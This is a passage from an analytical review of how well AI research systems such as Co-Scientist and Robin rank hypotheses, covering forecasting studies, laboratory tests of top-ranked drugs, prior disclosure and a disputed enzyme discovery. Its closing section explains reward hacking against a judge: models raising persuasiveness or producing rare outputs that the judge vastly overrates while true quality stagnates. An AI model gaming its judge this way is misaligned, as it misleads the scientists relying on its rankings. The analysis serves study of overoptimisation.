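If Opus predicts that one idea will beat another by 2 standard deviations, the real difference will average about 1.6, which is a slope of about 0.8. The slopes for the other four models are also below 1. The predictions are therefore too extreme when used to estimate the size of a difference, and a laboratory weighing an expected gain against the cost of a test should shrink them. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of the ideas.

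The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models, which is reassuring for systems that judge their own hypotheses. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

### Forty-three research ideas, before and after the work

Most research ideas take longer than 15 minutes to test, and their results are harder to reduce to one number. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied ideas that took months to carry out. In their earlier study, expert reviewers scored language-processing ideas from human researchers and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rated the system's ideas higher.

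For the new study, 43 experts each carried out one idea. Si and colleagues assigned each expert a random idea from the topics that expert preferred, without saying whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen experts received human ideas and 24 received model ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished papers and code.

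The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the work. The last two columns show the correlation between an idea's first score and its second.

| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
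| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues did not select the ideas for their high scores, so the fall isn't the regression toward the mean that such selection would produce.

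The correlations matter more for ranking, and they are close to zero. Proposal scores barely predicted how reviewers would rate the finished projects. But the samples are small. With 24 ideas, the correlation of −0.32 for excitement is compatible with true values from about −0.64 to 0.09, so there may be no negative relationship. For effectiveness, the range is about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes the correlations towards zero. If each set of scores had a correlation of 0.7 with an idea's real quality, the two sets would have a correlation of only 0.49, even if carrying out the project revealed nothing new.

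The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the model's ideas included plans for evaluations by human participants, such as native speakers of several languages. These plans had impressed reviewers of at least one proposal, but the experts carrying out the ideas used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result. In a tournament, a judge may similarly reward a hypothesis for an ambitious test that nobody will run.

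These were all language-processing projects, mostly about new ways to prompt a model, and the model that wrote the ideas dates from 2024. Reviewers gave the scores both before and after the experiments. The second effectiveness score is their judgment of the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a measured drop in virus would be.

### How well people forecast replications

Replication studies can be used to measure how well people forecast experimental results. Before the results come in, researchers can answer a survey or trade in a prediction market, where a contract pays out if the finding replicates and its price estimates the probability that it will. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues pooled forecasts for 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of which replicated. The markets were right 73% of the time. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices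 and 0.56 for average survey answers.

Those forecasters could read the original paper, including its sample size and p-value. Someone ranking 30 untested drugs has much less information, so a correlation of 0.58 between a score and experimental results would be impressive for new hypotheses.

Forecasts were far worse in laboratory biology. In 2017, Benjamin and colleagues asked cancer researchers to predict the results of the first replications from the project that later spent about $53,000 per experiment. On average, the researchers gave a replication a 75% chance of being statistically significant, as the original had been, but none of the five completed replications was significant. Five is a small sample, but if each replication had a 75% chance and the results were independent, all five would fail only about once in 1,000 times. Researchers with more expertise in the topic were less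 accurate, so a laboratory can't assume that the closest specialist is the best forecaster.

### Why ranking new hypotheses is harder

In BrainBench and multiple-choice questions, one option is always true, so the forecaster only has to compare the options. In a list of new hypotheses, the false ones usually far outnumber the true ones, so a model's top picks can be right much less often than its accuracy on those tests suggests. Suppose a model judge picks the working drug 80% of the time when it compares one working drug with one useless drug, and its scores for both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If it ranks a list of 30 drugs, three of which work, its top five will contain about 1.6 of the working drugs on average. That is a hit rate of just over 30%, about three times that of random picks. The judge's first choice will work about half the time.

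Published results are also poor practice for this task because negative results often go unpublished. Benchmarks built from papers therefore contain few experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and a model can do well on them by predicting that treatments work. That prediction would be wrong for 27 of the laboratory's 30 drugs.

It is hard for a system to predict results for its own hypotheses, mainly because it has already used much of its knowledge to write them. It leaves out drugs it can tell are hopeless, which are the easiest to rank correctly. The remaining candidates differ mainly in ways it can't judge. This is range restriction, where a correlation weakens because only high-scoring candidates remain. If a score has a correlation of 0.70 with results across all ideas and both follow bell curves, the correlation falls to about 0.51 among the half with the highest scores.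 It falls further if the system filters its ideas more strictly.

The table lists what each study measured. The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the tasks differ in how many answers were possible and how much the forecaster knew.

| Study | What forecasters predicted | What counted as the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Outcomes of 405 experiments in natural science | Results in papers | Models 14–26% correct, experts 20% |
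| BrainBench | Which of two neuroscience abstracts was real | The published abstract | Models 81% correct, experts 63% |
| Chen, Hu and Lu | Outcomes of 276 field experiments | Results in economics papers | Model 78% correct, with leakage likely |
| *Variable names provide priors* | Values in six new datasets, after 100 examples | Recorded values | R² of 0.76–0.90 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs | Score after one run | Correlations of 0.36–0.70 |
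| Si and colleagues | Quality of 43 language-processing ideas | Reviewers' scores for the finished projects | Correlations of −0.32 to 0.21 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Whether 103 social and behavioural findings would replicate | Results of the replications | Markets 73% correct, correlation of 0.58 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Whether cancer experiments would replicate | Results of five replications | Average forecast 75%, none replicated |

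## What happened when highly ranked hypotheses went to the laboratory

Laboratories have now tested a few dozen of the hypotheses that Co-Scientist and Robin ranked highly. These are new experiments on the systems' own proposals, so they resemble the running example more closely than any forecasting benchmark does. But after the ranking, people made choices such as which candidates to test, in which cells and at what dose, so they deserve part of the credit for any success.

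### Five leukaemia drugs from a list of 30

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. One was acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. For this leukaemia, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked drugs and chose five to test. They preferred drugs that act on several disease processes at once, especially if preclinical research already suggested a link to leukaemia.

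Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The team reports no such effect for pravastatin or dimethyl fumarate. Cerivastatin and pravastatin are statins that block the same enzyme, so a judge that considered only mechanism would have had little reason to rank one above the other. Their results may have differed because pravastatin enters most cells less easily. Cerivastatin is an awkward candidate for repurposing because its maker withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle damage.

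Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, gave the most striking result. Its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It was much higher in TK6, the non-leukaemic blood cell line used as the control. However, in an earlier phase II trial, binimetinib alone had limited efficacy in leukaemia patients whose cancer had RAS mutations and had resisted or returned after many treatments.

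Co-Scientist took that trial into account and suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. But in a later analysis of clinical factors, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because the drug doesn't interact badly with common antifungals. Gottweis and colleagues count this as a success, but such patients resemble those in the disappointing trial. The results in the dish can't show which group, if either, would benefit. The team calls these experiments a viability check and says they do not replace preclinical and clinical testing.

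### Three drugs without earlier evidence

In a second run, the team asked Co-Scientist for drugs that had no preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. The run used no expert feedback or DepMap scores, which estimate how much cancer cells depend on particular genes. Experts then reviewed the ranked list and selected nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6. Only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It is a research compound that blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress, and it lacks the safety record of an approved drug.

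| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 | Potency relative to TK6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM | 18 times as potent |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM | 1.25 times as potent |
| TK6 | Control | 180 nM | 1 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM | 0.21 times as potent |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM | 0.10 times as potent |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control, and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. They may be right, but KG-1a is only one cell line. If a hit has to harm leukaemia cells at a lower concentration than it harms the control, KIRA6 succeeded in only two of the four leukaemia lines, because the control cells were more sensitive than the other two.

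The comparison between the three drugs is also uneven, because the team reports the weak effects of nanvuranlat and leflunomide only in MOLM-13, the cell line in which KIRA6 did worst. A laboratory that had tested KIRA6 only in MOLM-13 and TK6 would probably have dropped it, and nanvuranlat or leflunomide might have done better in KG-1a.

The experiment also tested only part of the hypothesis. Co-Scientist proposed that KIRA6 would harm leukaemia cells by blocking IRE1α. The growth measurements support the claim that KIRA6 harms some of these cells, but they would look the same if the drug acted through another protein.

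### Seven drug combinations

Co-Scientist also proposed combinations of drugs, and the team tested seven of them in MOLM-13 and KG-1a cells. They were looking for synergy, where drugs do more together than their separate effects would lead one to expect. For pairs, they used the combination index:

$$CI=\frac{d_A}{D_A}+\frac{d_B}{D_B}$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the doses that together produce a given effect, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the doses at which each drug produces it alone. A value below 1 indicates synergy. If the combination requires only a quarter of the dose each drug needs alone, the index is 0.5.

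For a three-drug combination, the team used two other standards. One compares the combination with the best single drug. The other, Bliss independence, assumes that each drug acts without affecting the others. If two drugs inhibit growth by fractions $E_A$ and $E_B$, the expected joint effect is

$$E_A+E_B-E_AE_B$$

Two drugs that each inhibit growth by 50% should therefore inhibit it by 75% together. A pair that reached 65% would count as synergistic by the first standard, because it beats 50%, but as antagonistic by the second, because it falls short of 75%.

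The combinations were mostly synergistic in the MOLM-13 cell line, but in the KG-1a line the team found both synergy and antagonism, meaning that some drugs weakened each other's effects. A combination can also be synergistic at some doses and antagonistic at others, so the seven combinations don't give a simple hit rate. Without results for random combinations of similar drugs, nobody can tell whether Co-Scientist's choices were better than chance.

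### Liver scarring in organoids

The liver experiments are the only ones that compared Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, works on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage. His team asked Co-Scientist which changes in how cells package and mark their DNA (epigenomic changes) might contribute to scarring. Co-Scientist proposed three drug targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), BRD4 and DNMT1. Peltz chose two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reading the literature.

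Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. They grew human liver organoids whose collagen-producing cells glow, so the team could track scarring over time with a microscope. They added TGFβ, a protein that causes scarring, together with a drug against one of the targets.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
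| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. If the five targets had been split at random, three to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz, Co-Scientist would have received both working targets 30% of the time, so the comparison is encouraging but weak. It also involves only one scientist, and a drug can fail because of its dose or design even if its target matters. Counting drugs instead of targets gives Co-Scientist four successes out of five and Peltz none out of two, but the three BRD4 drugs are variations on one idea and shouldn't count as independent successes.

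Peltz had a good reason to choose EZH2, because drugs that block it had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. A literature-consistency score would have given EZH2 credit for both results, yet the drug didn't work in human organoids. The organoid result doesn't prove that the drug would fail in patients.

The study's best-known figure is that vorinostat reduced by 91% the changes that TGFβ causes in chromatin, the packaged form of DNA. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes this as blocking 91% of "a damage response", which a reader could easily mistake for a 91% reduction in scarring. The team added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the main test measured whether the drugs prevent new scars, but most patients already have scars when they see a doctor.

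### Robin's drugs for the eye

Robin's tournament ranked 30 drugs by how well they might help retinal cells engulf debris. Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five: exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632 and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. This tested the ranking more directly than Co-Scientist's leukaemia experiment did, because no expert panel chose among the 30. The preprint singles out one success, Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK).

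Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, had tripled. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest ABCA1 as a possible new drug target, though nobody has yet shown that this increase causes the extra engulfing or would help a patient. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

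The Robin preprint shows more human involvement than FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), which describes the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". Robin proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they clear away in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. When the literature gave several doses for a drug, the researchers used the highest. Specialists also had to write careful instructions for Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, before its results were reliable.

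The number of drugs the team tested is also unclear. The preprint's text gives five in the first round and ten in the second, but the announcement gives ten in the first. The preprint's methods list 21 compounds, or 20 treatments if AICAR and TUDCA count as one, which fits two rounds of ten better than rounds of five and ten. If the first round had ten drugs, its hit rate counting only Y-27632 was 10%, not 20%.

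The number of successes is also unclear. In a 2026 update to the announcement, Rodriques and colleagues say that the *Nature* version adds a test in human retinal stem cells and a second mechanism, in which an experimental drug called KL001 increases engulfing by altering the cells' daily rhythm. They know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. The preprint had already listed KL001 among its compounds, but its results don't discuss the drug. KL001 is newer to the field than ripasudil and further from use in patients, since nobody has given it to people.

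### Two readings of ripasudil

Finch calculated that ripasudil raised engulfing to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, but a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75 times.

The data came from flow cytometry, in which a machine measures the brightness of thousands of cells one at a time. An analyst has to set gates, which are boundaries on a plot that exclude debris, clumps and dead cells. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar, except that the human also subtracted background light. That step can't explain the gap. If $T$ is the average brightness with the drug, $C$ the average without it and $b$ the background, then whenever $T$ is larger than $C$,

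$$\frac{T-b}{C-b}\ \ge\ \frac{T}{C}$$

Subtracting the background therefore raises the ratio or leaves it unchanged. If the two analyses had differed only in background subtraction, Finch would have found an increase of 1.75-fold or less. The difference more likely comes from the gates or the averaging. A few very bright clumps can greatly raise an average if a loose gate includes them.

Robin can run Finch ten times on the same data and combine the results. This helps when the runs disagree, but not when they all make the same mistake. A laboratory that feeds results back to a hypothesis generator should have a person check the analysis first, because such a mistake can distort every later ranking.

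Ripasudil's advantage over Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. The higher concentration may explain the better result. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

### How little a handful of tests can show

Three successes out of five is a hit rate of 60%, but the procedure that produced it might have a long-run rate far from 60%. An exact 95% interval contains every rate that would not make the observed result too surprising. For $x$ successes in $n$ tests, its lower limit is the rate $p$ at which

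$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=0.025$$

The upper limit is the success rate at which the probability of $x$ or fewer successes is 0.025. With three successes in five trials, the limits are 15% and 95%.

| Test | Who chose the candidates | Level | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | Oncologists, from the top 30 | Cell line | 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
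| Co-Scientist, drugs without earlier evidence | Experts, from the ranked list | Cell line | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| Co-Scientist, liver targets | Experts, from the top of the list | Organoid | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| Peltz, liver targets | Peltz, from the literature | Organoid | 0 of 2 | 0–84% |
| Robin, first round, counting only Y-27632 | Researchers, taking the top five | Cell line | 1 of 5 | 1–72% |
| The same, if there were ten drugs | Unclear | Cell line | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |

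The intervals overlap too much to rank the methods. For example, Co-Scientist's hit rate fell from 60% (3 of 5 drugs) to 33% (1 of 3) when it had to avoid drugs with earlier evidence, but this drop could easily be due to chance. If the four successes were shuffled at random among the eight drugs, the first group would get at least three of them half the time.

A hit rate is also hard to interpret without a base rate. If only 10% of the drugs that the oncologists might have picked inhibit leukaemia cells, five random picks would include three or more successes less than 1% of the time. If 40% do, that would happen 32% of the time. The true base rate depends on the cells and on the dose that counts as a success, because many drugs harm cells at a high enough concentration. Gottweis and colleagues did not test a random sample of drugs to estimate it.

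### Why these results give no correlation

A team can't estimate a score's predictive validity from its top-ranked candidates alone. Suppose the laboratory with 30 drugs tests its five top-ranked drugs and three work, but it doesn't know how many of the other 25 would. If the score simply separates the top five from the rest, its correlation with the results depends almost entirely on the drugs nobody tested:

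| Working drugs among the other 25 | Correlation between score and result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0 |
| 25 | −0.60 |

The same three successes could have occurred whether the score ranks drugs very well, is useless, or ranks them backwards. Testing some low-ranked drugs would help distinguish these possibilities, and choosing which ones to test is a problem of experimental design.

Comparing ranks within the tested group wouldn't help much either. Three successes and two failures can be ordered in only ten ways, so even if all three successes ranked above both failures, chance alone would produce that order one time in ten.

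In the leukaemia experiment, the oncologists' choice of which drugs to test adds another unknown. If 60% of Co-Scientist's top 30 drugs would have worked, picking five at random would give three successes on average, and the credit would belong to the ranking. If only 20% would have worked, the oncologists could still have averaged three successes if their judgement tripled the success rate to 60%, and most of the credit would be theirs. The team could have distinguished these cases by testing five more drugs chosen at random from the same 30.

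Gottweis and colleagues call their laboratory validation preliminary and say that large-scale testing was infeasible. They don't claim to have measured a correlation. They also note that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it misses work behind paywalls and has little access to negative results.

### Results that somebody had already reported

A hypothesis can succeed in the laboratory because the system predicted well or because it had already read the answer. Prior disclosure means that a finding, or a large part of it, appeared before the system proposed it. This doesn't make the hypothesis less true. But if published claims of a certain kind hold up 70% of the time, a system that merely repeats them will have a hit rate of about 70% without predicting anything new.

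Co-Scientist's work on bacteria is the best illustration. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, with a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, can make their own shells and move between cells, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and Tiago Costa's group at Imperial College London had found out how the same islands reached so many species but had not published the answer, so they put the question to Co-Scientist.

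After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands use tails from many different phages to enter many different bacteria. This matched the group's unpublished experiments. It is the only case here in which the top-ranked hypothesis turned out to be right without an expert picking it out.

Still, much of the answer was already public. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands* (Alqurainy et al., 2023), from the same group, had reported that these islands spread by taking tails from phages. Co-Scientist had to infer that the tails come from phages that infect different species. That inference explains the observation, but it is a much smaller step than discovering the use of phage tails from scratch.

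Most of the other successes have a similar history:

| Success | What was already on record | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Binimetinib | A trial in leukaemia patients, with limited efficacy | Using it in newly diagnosed patients |
| KIRA6 | Research on IRE1α in this leukaemia | Using this compound |
| Vorinostat | Effects on scarring genes in human liver cells | Tests in organoids, with signs of regrowth |
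| Y-27632 | More engulfing in human retinal cells | Using it for dry macular degeneration |
| Ripasudil | ROCK inhibitors proposed for other retinal diseases | Using one for dry macular degeneration |

*Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a review, describes a 2021 study by Özel and colleagues in which vorinostat lowered the activity of collagen genes in a line of human liver cells that produce scar tissue. The review also describes a related drug that reduced liver scarring in mice. Google DeepMind acknowledges that one of Co-Scientist's successful drugs had appeared in "a handful of papers" on liver fibrosis and presents this as finding a needle in a haystack. That fairly describes a useful search, which is different from proposing an effect that nobody had seen.

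Robin's general strategy wasn't new either. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened for substances that make human retinal cells engulf more (*A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, 2020). Mao and Finnemann reported in a 2021 paper, which the Robin preprint cites, that blocking ROCK restored engulfing in retinal cells that lacked an important receptor. Ghareeb and colleagues claim more narrowly that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on engulfing.

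Once Y-27632 had worked, ripasudil was a natural next choice because it blocks the same enzyme. Critics on social media called the discovery obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that patients will benefit even if it was obvious. The team agreed that the discovery was not a "move 37", the famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

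White's point is right for patients, who need a drug that works no matter who thought of it first, but whether the drug's effect had already been reported matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding how far to trust a score. Robin's judge gives the most weight to existing evidence, so it should do best on drugs with reported effects. We can therefore infer little from its success with Y-27632 about how it would rank hypothesis B, the heartburn tablet with an effect that nobody has described.

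### The enzyme that two groups claim

A literature search can't find an earlier result that was never published. Anthropic ran into this problem after announcing on 23 September 2026 that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents picked out 3,500 of these genes, and a further selection reduced them to 20.

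One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART and says its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

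Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years but hadn't published their findings. They had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, carried by the Irish Times, 2026).

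Part of the system was already known. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic credits earlier research with identifying the reverse transcriptase and claims only the discovery of the repeated sequences and their possible significance. Mestre says his group had found those sequences more than a year earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also said that a team at Stanford independently described a similar but distinct system.

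NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Independent discovery is plausible because more than one group can search the DNA databases that contain the pattern, and a system with 950 agents can search many of them. But Anthropic hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how far those instructions pointed towards the answer. They also can't check the training data. Leakage and independent discovery would both produce similar findings, so the resemblance doesn't show which happened.

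Whoever deserves the credit, the phage experiment was a useful test because its answer was unpublished. Such tests are harder to run now that scientists use the same models to debug their code and polish their drafts. A laboratory that wants to test a system on one of the laboratory's unpublished results would also have to keep that result out of its conversations with the models from the day it first appears in the data.

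## What goes wrong when a system optimises for the judge's approval

A hypothesis can reach the top of a ranking because it is true, because it reads persuasively, or because the judge erred in its favour. A few laboratory tests of top-ranked hypotheses can't separate these reasons, and how often each one applies can change as a system searches harder.

### Truth, persuasiveness and noise

Write a hypothesis's score as

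$$S=T+P+N$$

$T$ is truth, meaning how strongly an experiment would support the hypothesis. $P$ is persuasiveness, meaning anything else about the text that affects the judge the same way on every reading, such as a familiar mechanism or a confident style. $N$ is noise, which varies from one reading to the next.

Suppose the three parts are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. The average truth of a hypothesis with score $s$ is then

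$$E[T\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(P)+\operatorname{Var}(N)}$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a version of this formula with truth and a single error term. Each part of the score contributes in proportion to its variance. If truth, persuasiveness and noise each have a standard deviation of one, the best of 30 hypotheses scores 3.5 on average, of which 1.2 comes from truth. The best of 1,000 scores 5.6, of which 1.9 comes from truth. The larger search finds a better hypothesis, but two-thirds of the extra score comes from persuasiveness and noise. If the judge scores the best of 1,000 again, the new noise averages zero, so the expected score drops from 5.6 to 3.7.

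That calculation assumes 1,000 different drugs. A system that rewrites its proposals may instead produce 1,000 versions of one proposal. Rewording a proposal doesn't change what the drug does to a virus, so the versions differ only in persuasiveness and noise, and the whole gain in score from picking the best one comes from those two. Under the same assumptions, the best of 1,000 versions of a proposal for a drug with average truth scores 4.6, which beats the 3.5 scored by the best of 30 different drugs.

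Training has a similar weakness. The model has to learn which drugs work to raise $T$, and the judge's score contains limited information about that. Every score is evidence of what the judge likes, which is all the model has to learn to raise $P$.

### Rare errors in a large search

Bell curves make extreme errors very rare, and a real judge may make them more often. Suppose 1% of candidates are decoys, false hypotheses that the judge nevertheless scores above everything else. A search through $n$ candidates avoids them all with probability $0.99^n$, so the chance that a decoy wins is

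$$1-0.99^n$$

The table counts a decoy's truth as zero, the average for all candidates, and otherwise uses the three-part model above.

| Candidates | Chance that a decoy wins | Winner's average truth without decoys | With 1% decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1.87 | 0.00 |

When some candidates are decoys, searching a little over 20 works best, and searching 1,000 does no better than picking at random. Testing five hypotheses instead of one helps in smaller searches. With 100 candidates, about one of the five tested hypotheses is a decoy on average, but with 1,000, all five are decoys about 97% of the time.

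This problem would barely show up in the usual checks on a judge. Only 2% of random pairs contain a decoy, so decoys can lower the judge's accuracy on random pairs by at most 2 percentage points. A judge that agrees well with experts on ordinary hypotheses can therefore still be useless for comparing the top-ranked hypotheses in a long list.

### Thin and heavy tails

Whether harder selection keeps finding better hypotheses depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Take drugs that either work or don't, with a base rate $\pi$ of 10%, and suppose that working drugs score one point higher on average. If $f$ is the probability density of the judge's errors, the chance that a drug with score $s$ works is

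$$\frac{\pi f(s-1)}{\pi f(s-1)+(1-\pi)f(s)}$$

A working drug needs an error of only $s-1$ to reach a score of $s$, while a useless one needs an error of $s$. How well the score distinguishes them depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 79% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
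| Exponential, density falling as $e^{-x}$ | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Heavy-tailed, density falling as $1/x^4$ | 26% | 14% | 12% |

If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a very high score almost guarantees that the drug works. With the heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is only about a third less common than an error of 9. A very high score is then usually due to a large error, and the chance that the drug works falls back towards the base rate.

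Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for outputs whose score exceeds some threshold, assuming the score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the errors have thin enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these outputs rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and the true value has much thinner ones, the average returns to what it would have been without selection.

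As a safeguard, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can leave nearly all its outputs unchanged and very occasionally write a text that the judge enormously overrates. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and the true value of its outputs doesn't improve.

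Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the size of the reward prevents this particular failure. A tournament that records only wins and losses has such a limit, but a decoy that wins every match would still rank first.

Their measurements were more reassuring than their theorems. The scores of two chat reward models were mostly consistent with thin tails, and when they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, its score rose only modestly. But neither model judged hypotheses. The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of truth, which they say seems false in practice. A judge of hypotheses probably breaks that assumption in a harmful direction by marking down surprising ideas that happen to be true.

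### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate this model, then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

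With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{training}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality began to fall later. Random errors that follow a bell curve would slow the rise in quality but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

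The best-of-n curve falls slowly after its peak. For this method, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the distance from the original model grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. If the peak came at 100 candidates, the best of 1,000 would keep 92% of the peak gain, and the gain would disappear only at about five million. This decline is far more gradual than in the decoy example, which shows what a small class of extreme errors could do and isn't a forecast for a typical judge. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model, so it needs closer monitoring, although it also reached a higher peak in these experiments.

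Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A laboratory that has tested five drugs, three of which worked, can make at most six informative comparisons, each between a drug that worked and one that didn't.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, and sets out to measure how much overoptimisation limits achievable performance. For AI research assistants, the more useful recent studies train models to write research ideas and then use a different judge to assess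 whether they have improved.

### Training on a rubric

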